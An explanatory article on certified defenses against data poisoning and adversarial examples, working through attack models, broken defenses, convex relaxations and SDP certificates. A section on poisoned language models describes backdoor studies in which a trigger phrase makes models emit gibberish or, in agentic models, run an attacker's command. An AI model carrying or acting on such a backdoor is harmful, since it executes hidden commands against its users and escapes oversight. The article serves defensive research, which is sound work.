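# Certified defenses against data poisoning and adversarial examples by Steinhardt, Koh, Raghunathan and Liang

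## What a certified defense is

A certified defense is a method of building or training a machine learning system that comes with a computed limit on the harm an attacker can do. The limit holds for every attacker of a stated kind, including those who use techniques nobody has thought of yet. Researchers at Stanford University developed the idea for two threats. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (NIPS 2017), Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang bounded the damage from false training data. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (ICLR 2018), Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang bounded the damage from small changes to a test image.

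### One classifier, two attackers

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples how to label new ones. For example, a classifier can learn from thousands of labeled images of handwritten digits to sort new images into ones and sevens. Each image has 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters to fool a classifier that has already been trained. For example, the attacker might shift the brightness of many pixels in an image of a seven, by amounts a person would hardly notice, so that the classifier labels it "one". In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data instead. If the developer gathers training images from the public, anyone with a user account may be able to add false ones, and the resulting classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

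An exact claim about either threat requires an attack model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. For test images, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang let the attacker change each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation size. With ε = 0.1, every pixel may move by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. The attacker knows the network completely. For poisoning, the attacker may add false examples, up to a fraction α of the number of clean ones, but cannot change the clean ones. With 10,000 clean images and α = 0.03, the attacker may add up to 300 false images. The attacker knows the clean data and the defender's training procedure. In a later paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) also let the attacker see the test data. Real attackers may know less, but a defense that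 holds against a better-informed attacker also holds against them.

A certificate is a computed upper bound on the error or loss that any attacker within the attack model can cause. Loss is a numerical penalty for bad predictions, which training is meant to reduce. The bound doesn't apply to attacks outside the attack model, so a certificate for pixel changes of up to 0.1 gives no guarantee against someone who rotates the image.

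### Why testing gives only a lower bound

The worst-case error of a classifier is its error rate under the strongest attack that the attack model allows. Researchers can rarely compute it, so they usually attack the classifier and count its errors. A standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the network's loss, while keeping each pixel within ε of its original value.

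Suppose PGD fools the classifier on 12 of 100 test images. The worst-case error is then at least 12%. It might be 60%, if a better attack exists. Trying more attacks can push the figure up but can never show that the search is over. A certificate approaches the same unknown number from the other side:

error under a known attack ≤ worst-case error ≤ certificate

If a certificate gives this classifier an upper bound of 30%, its true worst-case error is between 12% and 30%, whatever attacks people invent later. The bound is useful only if it is reasonably low, since a bound of 100% holds for every classifier.

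The lower bound can be far below the true value. Locus Lab (2019), a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that most attacks are heuristics that may miss the worst case, so a weak attack with poorly chosen settings can make a defense look successful.

### Defenses that broke

Defensive distillation is the best-known example. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained two networks. They divided the first network's final scores by a "temperature" such as 100, which softened the probability it gave each digit. They then trained the second network to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and ran it at temperature 1. The success rate of attacks on one network fell from 95% to less than 0.5%.

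Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attacks had failed. Training at temperature 100 inflates the network's final scores; in their reimplementation, the scores' average combined size rose from 5.8 to 482. The existing attack picked pixels by their effect on these raw scores, so it gave weight to large changes that made no difference to the answer. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by the temperature again before computing anything and made two other small changes. They could then make the network classify 96.4% of images as a digit of their choice, altering about 36 pixels on average. The same attack worked 86% of the time on an ordinary network. They had tuned it to distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair, but distillation clearly gave very little protection. The following month, Carlini and Wagner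 (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (May 2017) assumed that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a repaired version.

This was the record when Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang asked whether one could end the arms race. It soon got worse. In February 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted to ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients". These defenses garbled the gradient, the slope information that attacks such as PGD follow, but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying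 within the attack model that each paper specified.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, like a rising column of mercury. The row changes in jumps, which have no usable gradient. In the original evaluation, accuracy was 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged but substituted a smooth curve for the jumps whenever they needed a gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

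Two of the nine defenses held up. Both used adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly, and the stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation size. So a defense without a certificate can be good, but it is hard to know which ones are. The study listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and researchers began to assume that a defense without these signs was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) later argued that the list misses some cases and is not conclusive.

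In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues examined only non-certified defenses. They left out two papers with provable claims, one of them by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. The results therefore don't show that certified defenses outperform others, and confidence in a certificate has to come from its derivation.

Poisoning has a similar history. Common filters for suspicious training data failed against attacks designed to evade them, even though the filters had looked sound when they stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried.

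### The linear classifier, where the bound is exact

Anyone can compute the worst case for a linear classifier by hand. The classifier multiplies each feature of the input, such as a pixel, by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant. It outputs "seven" if the total is positive and "one" if it is negative. For an image of a seven, the total is the margin, the amount by which the classifier gets the answer right.

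Take three features with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and an image with margin 0.5. If the attacker may move each feature by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to lower the features with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight, each by the full ε. No feature's best move depends on what the others do. The loss of margin is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

worst-case margin = margin − ε × (|2| + |−1| + |0.5|) = 0.5 − 3.5ε

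At ε = 0.1 the attacker can reduce the margin of 0.5 by at most 0.35. This leaves 0.15, so the prediction is certified, meaning that no attack allowed by the threat model can change it. At ε = 0.15 the attacker can reduce the margin by 0.525, with 0.3 coming from the first feature, 0.15 from the second and 0.075 from the third. The margin falls to −0.025 and the prediction changes. The calculation gives the attack as well as the bound. The prediction stops being certified at ε = 0.5/3.5, or about 0.143.

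Repeating this for every test image and counting those whose worst-case margin is not positive gives the worst-case error of the classifier exactly. (If some pixels are already near 0 or 1, the attacker has less room than the formula assumes. The result is then still a valid upper bound, though perhaps a slightly pessimistic one.)

The formula also shows why tiny changes to the input can have a large effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that even a linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, because many small effects add up. With 784 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.05, changing each pixel by 0.1 can reduce the margin by 3.92.

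### Why the exact calculation breaks down

A neural network passes its input through layers of units, and the most common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit's input changes sign, the network behaves like a linear classifier and the formula above would apply. But changing the pixels can switch units on or off, and each switch changes the effective weight of every pixel, so the attacker can no longer choose the best change to each pixel separately.

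One could go through all the on-off patterns and solve a linear problem for each. But n units can have 2ⁿ patterns, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex*, and for 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They also proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their program, Reluplex, delays splitting into cases for as long as it can. They used it to prove several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Exact methods like this give the true answer when they finish. But *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), a follow-up to the ICLR paper, reports that in earlier work they could take several hours or more for a single image, on networks with around 100 hidden units.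 Researchers are still extending these methods, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are commonly used in image recognition.

With poisoned data the obstacle is different, because the attacker wants the false examples that produce the worst classifier, but the classifier exists only after the defender has trained on them. Testing each candidate set of false examples therefore requires a training run, and moving one example slightly changes the result. Koh and colleagues describe this nested problem as intractable to solve exactly, and note that even the usual step-by-step searches for a good solution are slow.

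### Relaxation, duality and semidefinite programs

Both Stanford papers replace the attacker's hard maximization with an easier problem whose answer is at least as high. If that answer is tolerable, the true one is too, so there is no need to compute the true one exactly.

The usual way to do this is a convex relaxation. The attacker's options form a set, often one with an awkward shape, and the defender encloses it in a larger set that is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A search for the highest value of a linear quantity over a convex set cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. Because the larger set includes every real option, the maximum over it is at least as high as the maximum over the real options. The result is less precise, however, because the larger set also includes attacks that no attacker could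 carry out.

The mechanism can be illustrated with a small puzzle in which three people who all quarrel with one another must be divided between two rooms, separating as many quarreling pairs as possible. At most two of the three pairs can be separated, because two people must always share a room. Each person is assigned a number s, which is +1 for one room and −1 for the other. The product of two people's numbers is −1 if they are apart and +1 if they are together, so each pair adds (1 − product)/2 to the count of separated pairs. Trying every division is feasible for three people but not for three hundred, and the general version of the puzzle, known as maximum cut, is NP-hard.

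The relaxed problem replaces each number with an arrow of length 1, and each product with the dot product of two arrows, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The original divisions are the cases in which all the arrows lie along one line. But the arrows can also point 120 degrees apart, which makes every dot product −0.5, so every pair contributes 0.75 and the total is 2.25. This answer is slightly too high. It could not have been too low, because the relaxed problem still includes every original division.

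This relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, or SDP. The dot products between every pair of arrows in a set form a square matrix, and the matrices that arise this way are exactly the symmetric ones with no negative eigenvalues. An SDP maximizes a linear function over this convex set of matrices, subject to linear constraints. Standard algorithms solve it efficiently unless the matrix is very large.

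Duality gives a second way to find an upper bound, without searching over the attacker's options. In the puzzle, the square of s₁ + s₂ + s₃ cannot be negative. It expands to 3 plus twice the sum of the three pairwise products, so that sum is at least −1.5, and the number of separated pairs, (3 − sum)/2, is at most 2.25 for every division. The dual of a maximization problem is the problem of finding the lowest bound that an argument of this kind can prove. Every candidate considered along the way gives a valid bound, so if a computer stops early, the certificate is looser but still correct. The dual also lets a defender lower the bound while training a network, which is how Raghunathan and colleagues used it.

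How much precision a relaxation loses depends on the problem. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports on a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. The proof implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the one an SDP relaxation gives. This result concerns the hardest instances of each problem, and a particular trained network may well be easier to bound tightly.

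The two papers apply the strategy with different rigor. For altered images, the relaxed problem is a semidefinite program (SDP) for networks with one hidden layer, and the bound is proven. For poisoned data, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang replace the test loss with the highest training loss the attacker can force on the clean and poisoned data together. This relies on two assumptions about the data, and they call the resulting bounds approximate.

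## Bounding the damage from poisoned training data

### The game and the filters

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* treats poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game starts with n clean training examples, a random sample of the cases the classifier will later face. The attacker, who knows these examples and the defender's algorithm, adds αn poisoned ones, and the defender trains on the mixture without knowing which are which. The attacker tries to maximize the average test loss on ordinary inputs. The bound does not cover attacks on one chosen image or one group of users.

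If a defender trains on all the data, a single extreme point can corrupt the model. The usual remedy is data sanitization, which removes anomalous-looking points before training. The points a filter lets through form its feasible set, and an attacker gains nothing by placing points outside it.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang analyzed two filters. Both use the centroid of each class, which is the average of all its examples. A point x passes them if

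sphere: distance from x to its own centroid ≤ r

slab: |(x − own centroid) · (own centroid − other centroid)| ≤ s

The sphere filter removes a "seven" that is too far from the average seven in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the direction that separates sevens from ones, and removes a "seven" that is too far from the average seven either way. The defender sets the thresholds, r for the sphere and s for the slab, for example so that the filters remove 30% of the data.

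On what remains, the defender trains a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that minimizes the hinge loss:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − margin)

A misclassified example has a margin of zero or less, so its hinge loss is at least 1. The average hinge loss is therefore at least as high as the error rate, and if the average loss is at most 0.07, the error rate is at most 7%.

### From test loss to a number one can compute

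The derivation starts from the test loss, which nobody can compute in advance, and replaces it in three steps.

The first step replaces the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data. The two are close if the data set is large and the defender limits the size of the weights, so that the model cannot overfit. The second step adds the loss on the poisoned points that pass the filter. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total. The third step assumes that the filter removes only poisoned points and leaves the clean data whole. The total is then exactly the quantity that the defender minimizes in training. The highest value the attacker can force is the minimax loss M:

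M = max over feasible poison of [min over θ of (total loss of θ on clean and poisoned data) / n]

Here θ is the model's weights. Computing M still requires a training run for every candidate set of poison, so Steinhardt, Koh and Liang swapped the max and the min. The defender now chooses a model first, and the attacker responds to it. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the resulting value is at least as high as M.

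The swap also makes the attacker's problem much easier. With the model fixed, each false example adds its own loss regardless of the others, so the attacker should find the single worst feasible point and add αn copies of it. This gives

U(θ) = average clean loss of θ + α × highest loss of θ at any feasible point

and M ≤ U(θ) for every θ. Suppose some model has a clean loss of 0.03, its loss at the worst feasible point is 0.2, and α is 0.3. Then U(θ) = 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Whatever poison the attacker adds, this model is available to the defender at a total loss of at most 0.09, and training finds the model with the lowest total. So M is at most 0.09, even if the defender ends up with quite different weights. A second model with a clean loss of 0.05 and a worst-point loss of 0.1 would lower the bound to 0.08.

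### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

Steinhardt and colleagues used online learning, a family of methods that update a model after each new example, to find a good θ. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and on that point. For an SVM, finding that point is fast because it only requires minimizing a linear function within the sphere and slab.

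After αn rounds, the lowest U(θ) found is the upper bound. The αn points the algorithm chose also form an attack. Training on them and the clean data gives a loss that an attacker can force, so M lies between this loss and the bound. The gap is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its models did per round than the best single model in hindsight. Average regret shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, so on large data sets the attack's loss is close to the bound.

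The inequality M ≤ U(θ) is proved for a filter that the attacker cannot influence. The link between M and the test loss is approximate because the first step assumes that clean training loss is close to test loss, and the third assumes that the filter does not remove clean points that matter. The latter assumption could fail if the attacker can influence the filter. Koh and colleagues note that an attacker might place points so that the defender throws out especially useful clean data, but they did not study this strategy.

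### Results with a perfect filter

The first experiments gave the defender an "oracle" filter, which uses the true centroids. No real defender has such a filter, but an attack that defeats it would probably also defeat ordinary filters.

Two image data sets were hard to poison. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens. Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each converted into 2,048 features by an existing neural network. With 30% poison, the certified error was 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, and no attack tested raised the error above 4% on either. The paper's own attack was stronger than two older ones, one that flips labels and one that moves the false points step by step to raise the test loss. The paper's attack put most of its points close to a single spot on the edge of the feasible set.

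The IMDB data set of 25,000 reviews was far easier to attack. With 3% poison, or 750 false reviews, the error rose from 12% to 23%, despite the oracle. The classifier sees each review as a list of which words it contains, out of 89,527. Most words are barely related to whether the reviewer liked the film, but they give the attacker thousands of extra directions in which to move without leaving the feasible set. The bound was also looser, because the authors had to allow fractions of a word when computing it and then round the attack points to whole numbers.

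### When the attacker can move the filter

A real defender has to estimate the centroids from data that already contains the poison. On MNIST-1-7, this made little difference with up to 5% poison, where the highest training loss was 0.12. With 30% poison, the test error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish.

This happens because the slab filter measures positions only along the line between the two class centroids. A large group of poisoned points pulls the centroid of its class toward itself, which rotates the line. A direction in which the filter used to block large deviations is now mostly perpendicular to the line, so the filter barely restricts movement in that direction. The attacker can then place points far on the wrong side of the other class, well outside the original feasible set, because the sphere filter alone is too loose to prevent it.

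When the filter depends on the poisoned data, the bound is harder to compute, because each false point changes the filter for all the others. The worst attack needs at most four distinct locations, two in each class. The bound depends on these locations only through the dot products among seven vectors: the four attack points, the two clean centroids and the model's weights. A semidefinite program over a 7 × 7 matrix can therefore find the most damaging locations for any given division of the poison among the four points. The researchers tried many random divisions and kept the worst. A random search can miss the worst case, so the computed bound could be slightly too low, and the guarantee is weaker than for a fixed filter. The proof that the bound and the attack converge no longer applies either.

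The authors state two further limits. The method requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks, because an attacker might steer their training into a bad local minimum. It also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have. The authors therefore offer it as a way to compare defenses on known data sets at the design stage, not as a guarantee of a deployed system's performance.

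### Why common filters failed

In the 2018 follow-up, Koh and colleagues attacked five sanitization rules by adding at most 3% poisoned data. Two were the sphere and slab rules. The other three removed points with a high training loss, points far from their fifth-nearest neighbor, and points that did not fit the main patterns of variation in the data. Each rule removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, but the attacks still raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a set of spam and ordinary emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

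These rules compare each point with the rest of the data, which includes the poison. False points that sit close together are one another's neighbors, so none of them looks isolated. The model also tends to fit a cluster more closely than a lone point, which lowers the cluster's training loss. Crowding the false points together need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for an SVM and a fixed filter with a convex feasible set for each class, poison at two distinct locations, one per class, can reproduce the effect of any attack.

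Clustering the poisoned points is less effective for evading the sphere and slab rules, because a small amount of poison barely moves a centroid. The attacker instead searched for the most harmful points within the region those rules permit. The results depended on the dataset, as the 2017 certificates would suggest. One of the new attacks raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% with 3% poison but hardly affected MNIST-1-7.

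### Guarantees for single predictions

The 2017 certificate limits the average error, so it does not show whether a particular prediction is safe. Later researchers certified predictions one at a time. The best-known method is Deep Partition Aggregation, by Levine and Feizi. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) explains and extends it. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by the number of parts and takes the remainder. A false example therefore enters only one part and does not change where other examples go, so it changes at most one vote.

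Suppose 11 models vote on a photograph, eight for "cat" and three for "dog". Adding one false example can turn at most one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote. Two false examples would leave "cat" ahead by at least 6 to 5, but three could put "dog" ahead. The prediction is therefore certified against any two added examples.

This argument requires no convex loss, no filter and no assumption about how test data resemble training data. But the method reduces accuracy, since each model learns from only a small share of the data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Deep Partition Aggregation certified correct predictions for more than 46% of test images against 10 false examples, and for about 34% against 20. Wang and colleagues improved the certified share by up to 3.87 percentage points by using each example to train several models, with the overlap carefully arranged. Ten images are only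 0.02% of the training set, far less than the 30% poison in the 2017 experiments, but the task is much harder and the guarantee covers each prediction separately.

A related approach trains the voting models on random samples of the data. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also add random noise to the examples, which helps if the attacker can change each one only slightly. They certified models against backdoors, in which the attacker alters both training examples and the test image to trigger a wrong answer. On images of ones and sevens, they kept more than 45% certified accuracy with 2% of the training data poisoned, while the certified accuracy of an earlier method that adds noise without sampling fell to zero beyond 0.5%. The attacker could change each image by no more than the equivalent of turning one black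 pixel white. Rose and Oprea also tested all ten digits without a backdoor trigger, and when they doubled the permitted change to training images, the noise gave almost no advantage over sampling alone. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 10,000 models for the digit experiments.

### Certifying the training process itself

Another approach certifies a single model by following its training step by step. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) replaces each weight with an interval. At every step, it computes the lowest and highest adjustment that any permitted poisoning could cause and updates the interval to cover both. The final intervals contain every model the attacker could have produced. If all of them give a test image the same label, that prediction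 is certified. When the attacker may insert arbitrary examples, the trainer must also cap each example's influence on each weight, because otherwise the intervals would have no limit.

This takes much less computation than voting. For flipped labels on MNIST, the certificates took a few seconds to compute, compared with about 20 hours for Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models. But voting gave the stronger guarantee in every comparison. The intervals treat each weight separately, so they also cover combinations of weights that no real attack could produce, and this excess grows as training continues.

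Exact optimization can remove much of this slack, but it takes much more computing time. On a toy problem with 128 training points and one flipped label, the interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 340. Optimizing over the whole training run took 54 minutes and reduced the width to 15. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) also includes the test predictions in the optimization problem. Like the 2017 paper, it produces a bound and a matching attack, but it avoids that paper's approximations, so the bound is the true worst case. So far this works only for small linear models, and each result holds for one fixed starting point and one order of the data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) addresses certification against attackers who watch the learner during training and adapt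 their poison.

### Poisoned language models

Nothing comparable protects large language models, which learn from huge amounts of public web text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

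For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. A poisoned fraction α that sounds negligible can therefore be enough for an attack, and attacks get no harder as training sets grow. Since 250 false documents could change 250 votes, a voting defense would need the winning answer to lead by more than 500 votes. That would take more than 500 separate language models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the data.

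Backdoors can also survive the later training that turns a language model into an agent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and then used only clean data to teach the models to run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The attack still worked occasionally at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%.

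In the 2017 formula, adding clean data lowers α, which reduces the damage an attacker can do. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can instead strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, which contained no German, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

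Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always occur together, and the model tends to link the hidden trait to the task. In the clean data, the task appears without the trait, so the name becomes the better explanation. They saw the same pattern in a small image classifier trained on 500 digits with a white patch in the corner, all mislabeled as sevens. Adding 9,000 clean digits raised the share of other patched digits it classified as sevens from 10% to 61%. The other experiments used two small language models and poison the researchers made themselves, so the effect may differ in larger systems.

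This does not contradict the 2017 theorem, which concerns convex losses and average error on ordinary inputs. A backdoored model can have low average error and still do what the attacker wants whenever the trigger appears. But any filter that judges examples one by one has a problem, since the same 5,000 lists were harmless in one training set and created a backdoor in another. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

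## Bounding the damage from altered inputs

For a linear classifier, the weights alone determine how far an attacker can reduce the margin. In their ICLR 2018 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues derived a similar limit on this reduction for neural networks with one hidden layer. They later called it Grad-cert because it comes from the network's gradient.

### From the gradient to a certificate

The gradient lists how fast the margin changes as each pixel changes. For a linear classifier, it is the list of weights, which is the same for every image. For a network, it varies from image to image. The gradient at the original image can be misleading, because the margin may be flat there and steep a short distance away. Some of the broken defenses had trained networks to behave this way.

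Raghunathan and colleagues therefore considered the whole straight line from the original image to the altered one. Every point on it lies within the attack model, and the total change in the margin is the sum of the small changes along the way. Let G be the largest gradient norm in the allowed region, meaning the largest sum of the absolute slopes for all pixels. Then

worst-case margin ≥ margin − ε × G

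This is already slightly loose, because it assumes the steepest slope for the whole distance.

Computing G is still too hard. With one hidden layer, the slope for pixel j is

slope for pixel j = sum over hidden units i of (vᵢ × sᵢ × Wᵢⱼ)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from pixel j to unit i, and vᵢ is the unit's effect on the margin. The activation derivative sᵢ is 1 if a ReLU unit is on and 0 if it is off. Only the sᵢ depend on the image, and Raghunathan and colleagues let each of them take any value between 0 and 1. This covers every pattern that a real image can produce, as well as many that no image can produce. For example, a network with a single input x might have the margin ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x and so has a slope of 1. Allowing both units to be on at once would give a slope of 2.

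To handle the absolute values, the method multiplies each pixel's slope by a number tⱼ between −1 and 1 and maximizes the total over all tⱼ and sᵢ. The unknowns appear in products of pairs, much as in the maximum-cut problem, so the same relaxation to vectors applies, which makes the bound somewhat looser. The resulting semidefinite program has a matrix with one row per pixel, one per hidden unit and one extra, or 1,285 rows for 784 pixels and 500 units.

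The program contains the network's weights but not the image, so it only has to be solved once for each of the 45 pairs of digits. Each pair took about 10 minutes. Certifying an image then only requires comparing its margins with the stored bounds.

### Training against the certificate

Grad-cert was too high to be useful on networks trained in the usual way, so Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to make the certificate low. Solving semidefinite programs at every training step would have been far too slow, so they used the dual.

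Call the program's matrix of weights M and its number of rows D. For any list c of D numbers,

relaxed maximum ≤ D × λ + sum of the positive entries of c

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M after subtracting c from its diagonal, or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. To see why, split M into the part that remains after the subtraction and the part that c removed. The first part contributes at most λ times the sum of the arrows' squared lengths, which is at most D because no arrow is longer than 1. The second contributes at most the positive entries of c. The argument works for every c, so any value of the dual is a valid certificate.

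The right-hand side became a penalty in the training loss, and training adjusted the weights and c together. Each step needed only the top eigenvector of each matrix, which a standard iterative method finds quickly. Using only the nine pairs that include one randomly chosen digit made each step faster still. The penalty at the end of training gave a certificate almost as low as the one from fully solving the semidefinite programs.

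Another reason to train on an upper bound is that adversarial training, which minimizes the loss under one attack, can produce weights that resist that attack but not a stronger one. Training on an upper bound puts a high penalty on weights for which the bound is loose, so it tends to avoid them.

### Two certificates for handwritten digits

On MNIST, with all ten digits and ε = 0.1, the resulting network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images and about 15% under a PGD attack. The certificate showed that no attack within the threat model could push the error above 35%. Two networks whose training merely penalized large weights had more than 35% error under PGD alone. An adversarially trained network of the same size had only 11% error under PGD, but its certified error bound was much higher.

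At about the same time, Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used linear programming, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, to derive a bound. They first compute the lowest and highest input that each hidden unit can receive under attack. If this range does not include zero, the unit stays on or off and behaves linearly. Otherwise its graph is a bent line, which they enclose in a triangle by requiring the output to be at least 0, at least the input, and no higher than the line joining the graph's endpoints. They obtain a good dual solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network.

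This method handles several layers, including convolutional ones. Wong and Kolter's convolutional MNIST network had a certified error of 5.82% at ε = 0.1 and an error of 4.11% under PGD. Much of the improvement over the Stanford network's 35% came from the better architecture. When Wong and Kolter trained a network with 500 hidden units, like the Stanford one, its certified error was 26% and its error under PGD was 22%.

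Each certificate was nearly useless on the other group's network. The linear-programming bound, or LP-cert, guaranteed only that the Stanford network's error was at most 99%, and Grad-cert guaranteed only that Wong and Kolter's was at most 93%. In their follow-up, Raghunathan and colleagues attributed this to how each network was trained. LP-cert is looser when hidden units can switch on or off, and on a typical image 20% of them switched in Wong and Kolter's network, compared with 75% in the Stanford one. Grad-cert covers every conceivable image, so it is loose on a network whose gradient is small only near real digits. A robust network may therefore have a high certified error because the bound suits it poorly.

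### Writing the ReLU as quadratic constraints

The follow-up, presented at NeurIPS 2018, aimed at a certificate for networks that nobody had trained for it. Its starting point is that z = ReLU(x) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0

The equation forces z to equal either 0 or x, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The limits on a pixel, l ≤ x ≤ u, can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0. A semidefinite relaxation replaces the products with entries of a matrix, so each constraint becomes linear in those entries. In a deeper network, the same constraints apply to every layer, with each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs. The method also needs limits on the values of the intermediate units. Without them, the certified error was above 90%.

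Raghunathan and colleagues compared this bound, SDP-cert, with the earlier ones on 1,000 random MNIST images at ε = 0.1. The third network in the comparison had four layers and ordinary adversarial training.

| Error bound | Stanford network (2018) | Wong and Kolter's network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack (lower bound) | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| SDP-cert | 20% | 20% | 18% |
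| LP-cert | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Grad-cert | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The Stanford network's certified error fell from 35% to 20% without retraining, so most of the original gap between attack and certificate came from the looseness of the bound. SDP-cert even slightly beat LP-cert on the network trained to minimize LP-cert. The ICLR paper had reported 26% for LP-cert on that network, rather than 22%. On the adversarially trained network, LP-cert certified no images.

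SDP-cert is slow because, unlike Grad-cert, it has to be computed separately for each image. Each image took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, so 1,000 images would take more than 17 days.

### A worked example with two units

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows why SDP-cert is tighter. Both inputs lie between −ε and ε, and the attacker wants to maximize

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

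If both units are on, the total is 2x₁. If only one is on, the total is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. Either way it cannot exceed 2ε.

The linear program treats the units separately. Each unit's input ranges from −2ε to 2ε, so the top edge of its triangle is half the input plus ε. Adding the two edges gives x₁ + 2ε, which reaches 3ε when x₁ = ε.

In the semidefinite program, x₁ and x₂ become arrows of length at most ε, and the value of any quantity is its arrow's extent along a fixed direction. The equation z(z − x) = 0 now says that the arrow for z is perpendicular to the difference between z and x. This puts the tip of z on a sphere whose diameter is the arrow for x, so the largest possible value of z is half the value of x plus half the length of its arrow. For the two units together,

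total ≤ value of x₁ + ½ × (length of x₁ + x₂) + ½ × (length of x₁ − x₂)

The two lengths are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides of at most ε, so their squares add up to at most 4ε². This means they can't both be 2ε, which would again give 3ε. Their sum is largest when both are √2ε, which gives a bound of (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. This is still too high, because it allows x₂ to be perpendicular to the fixed direction, where it adds to the length but not to the value.

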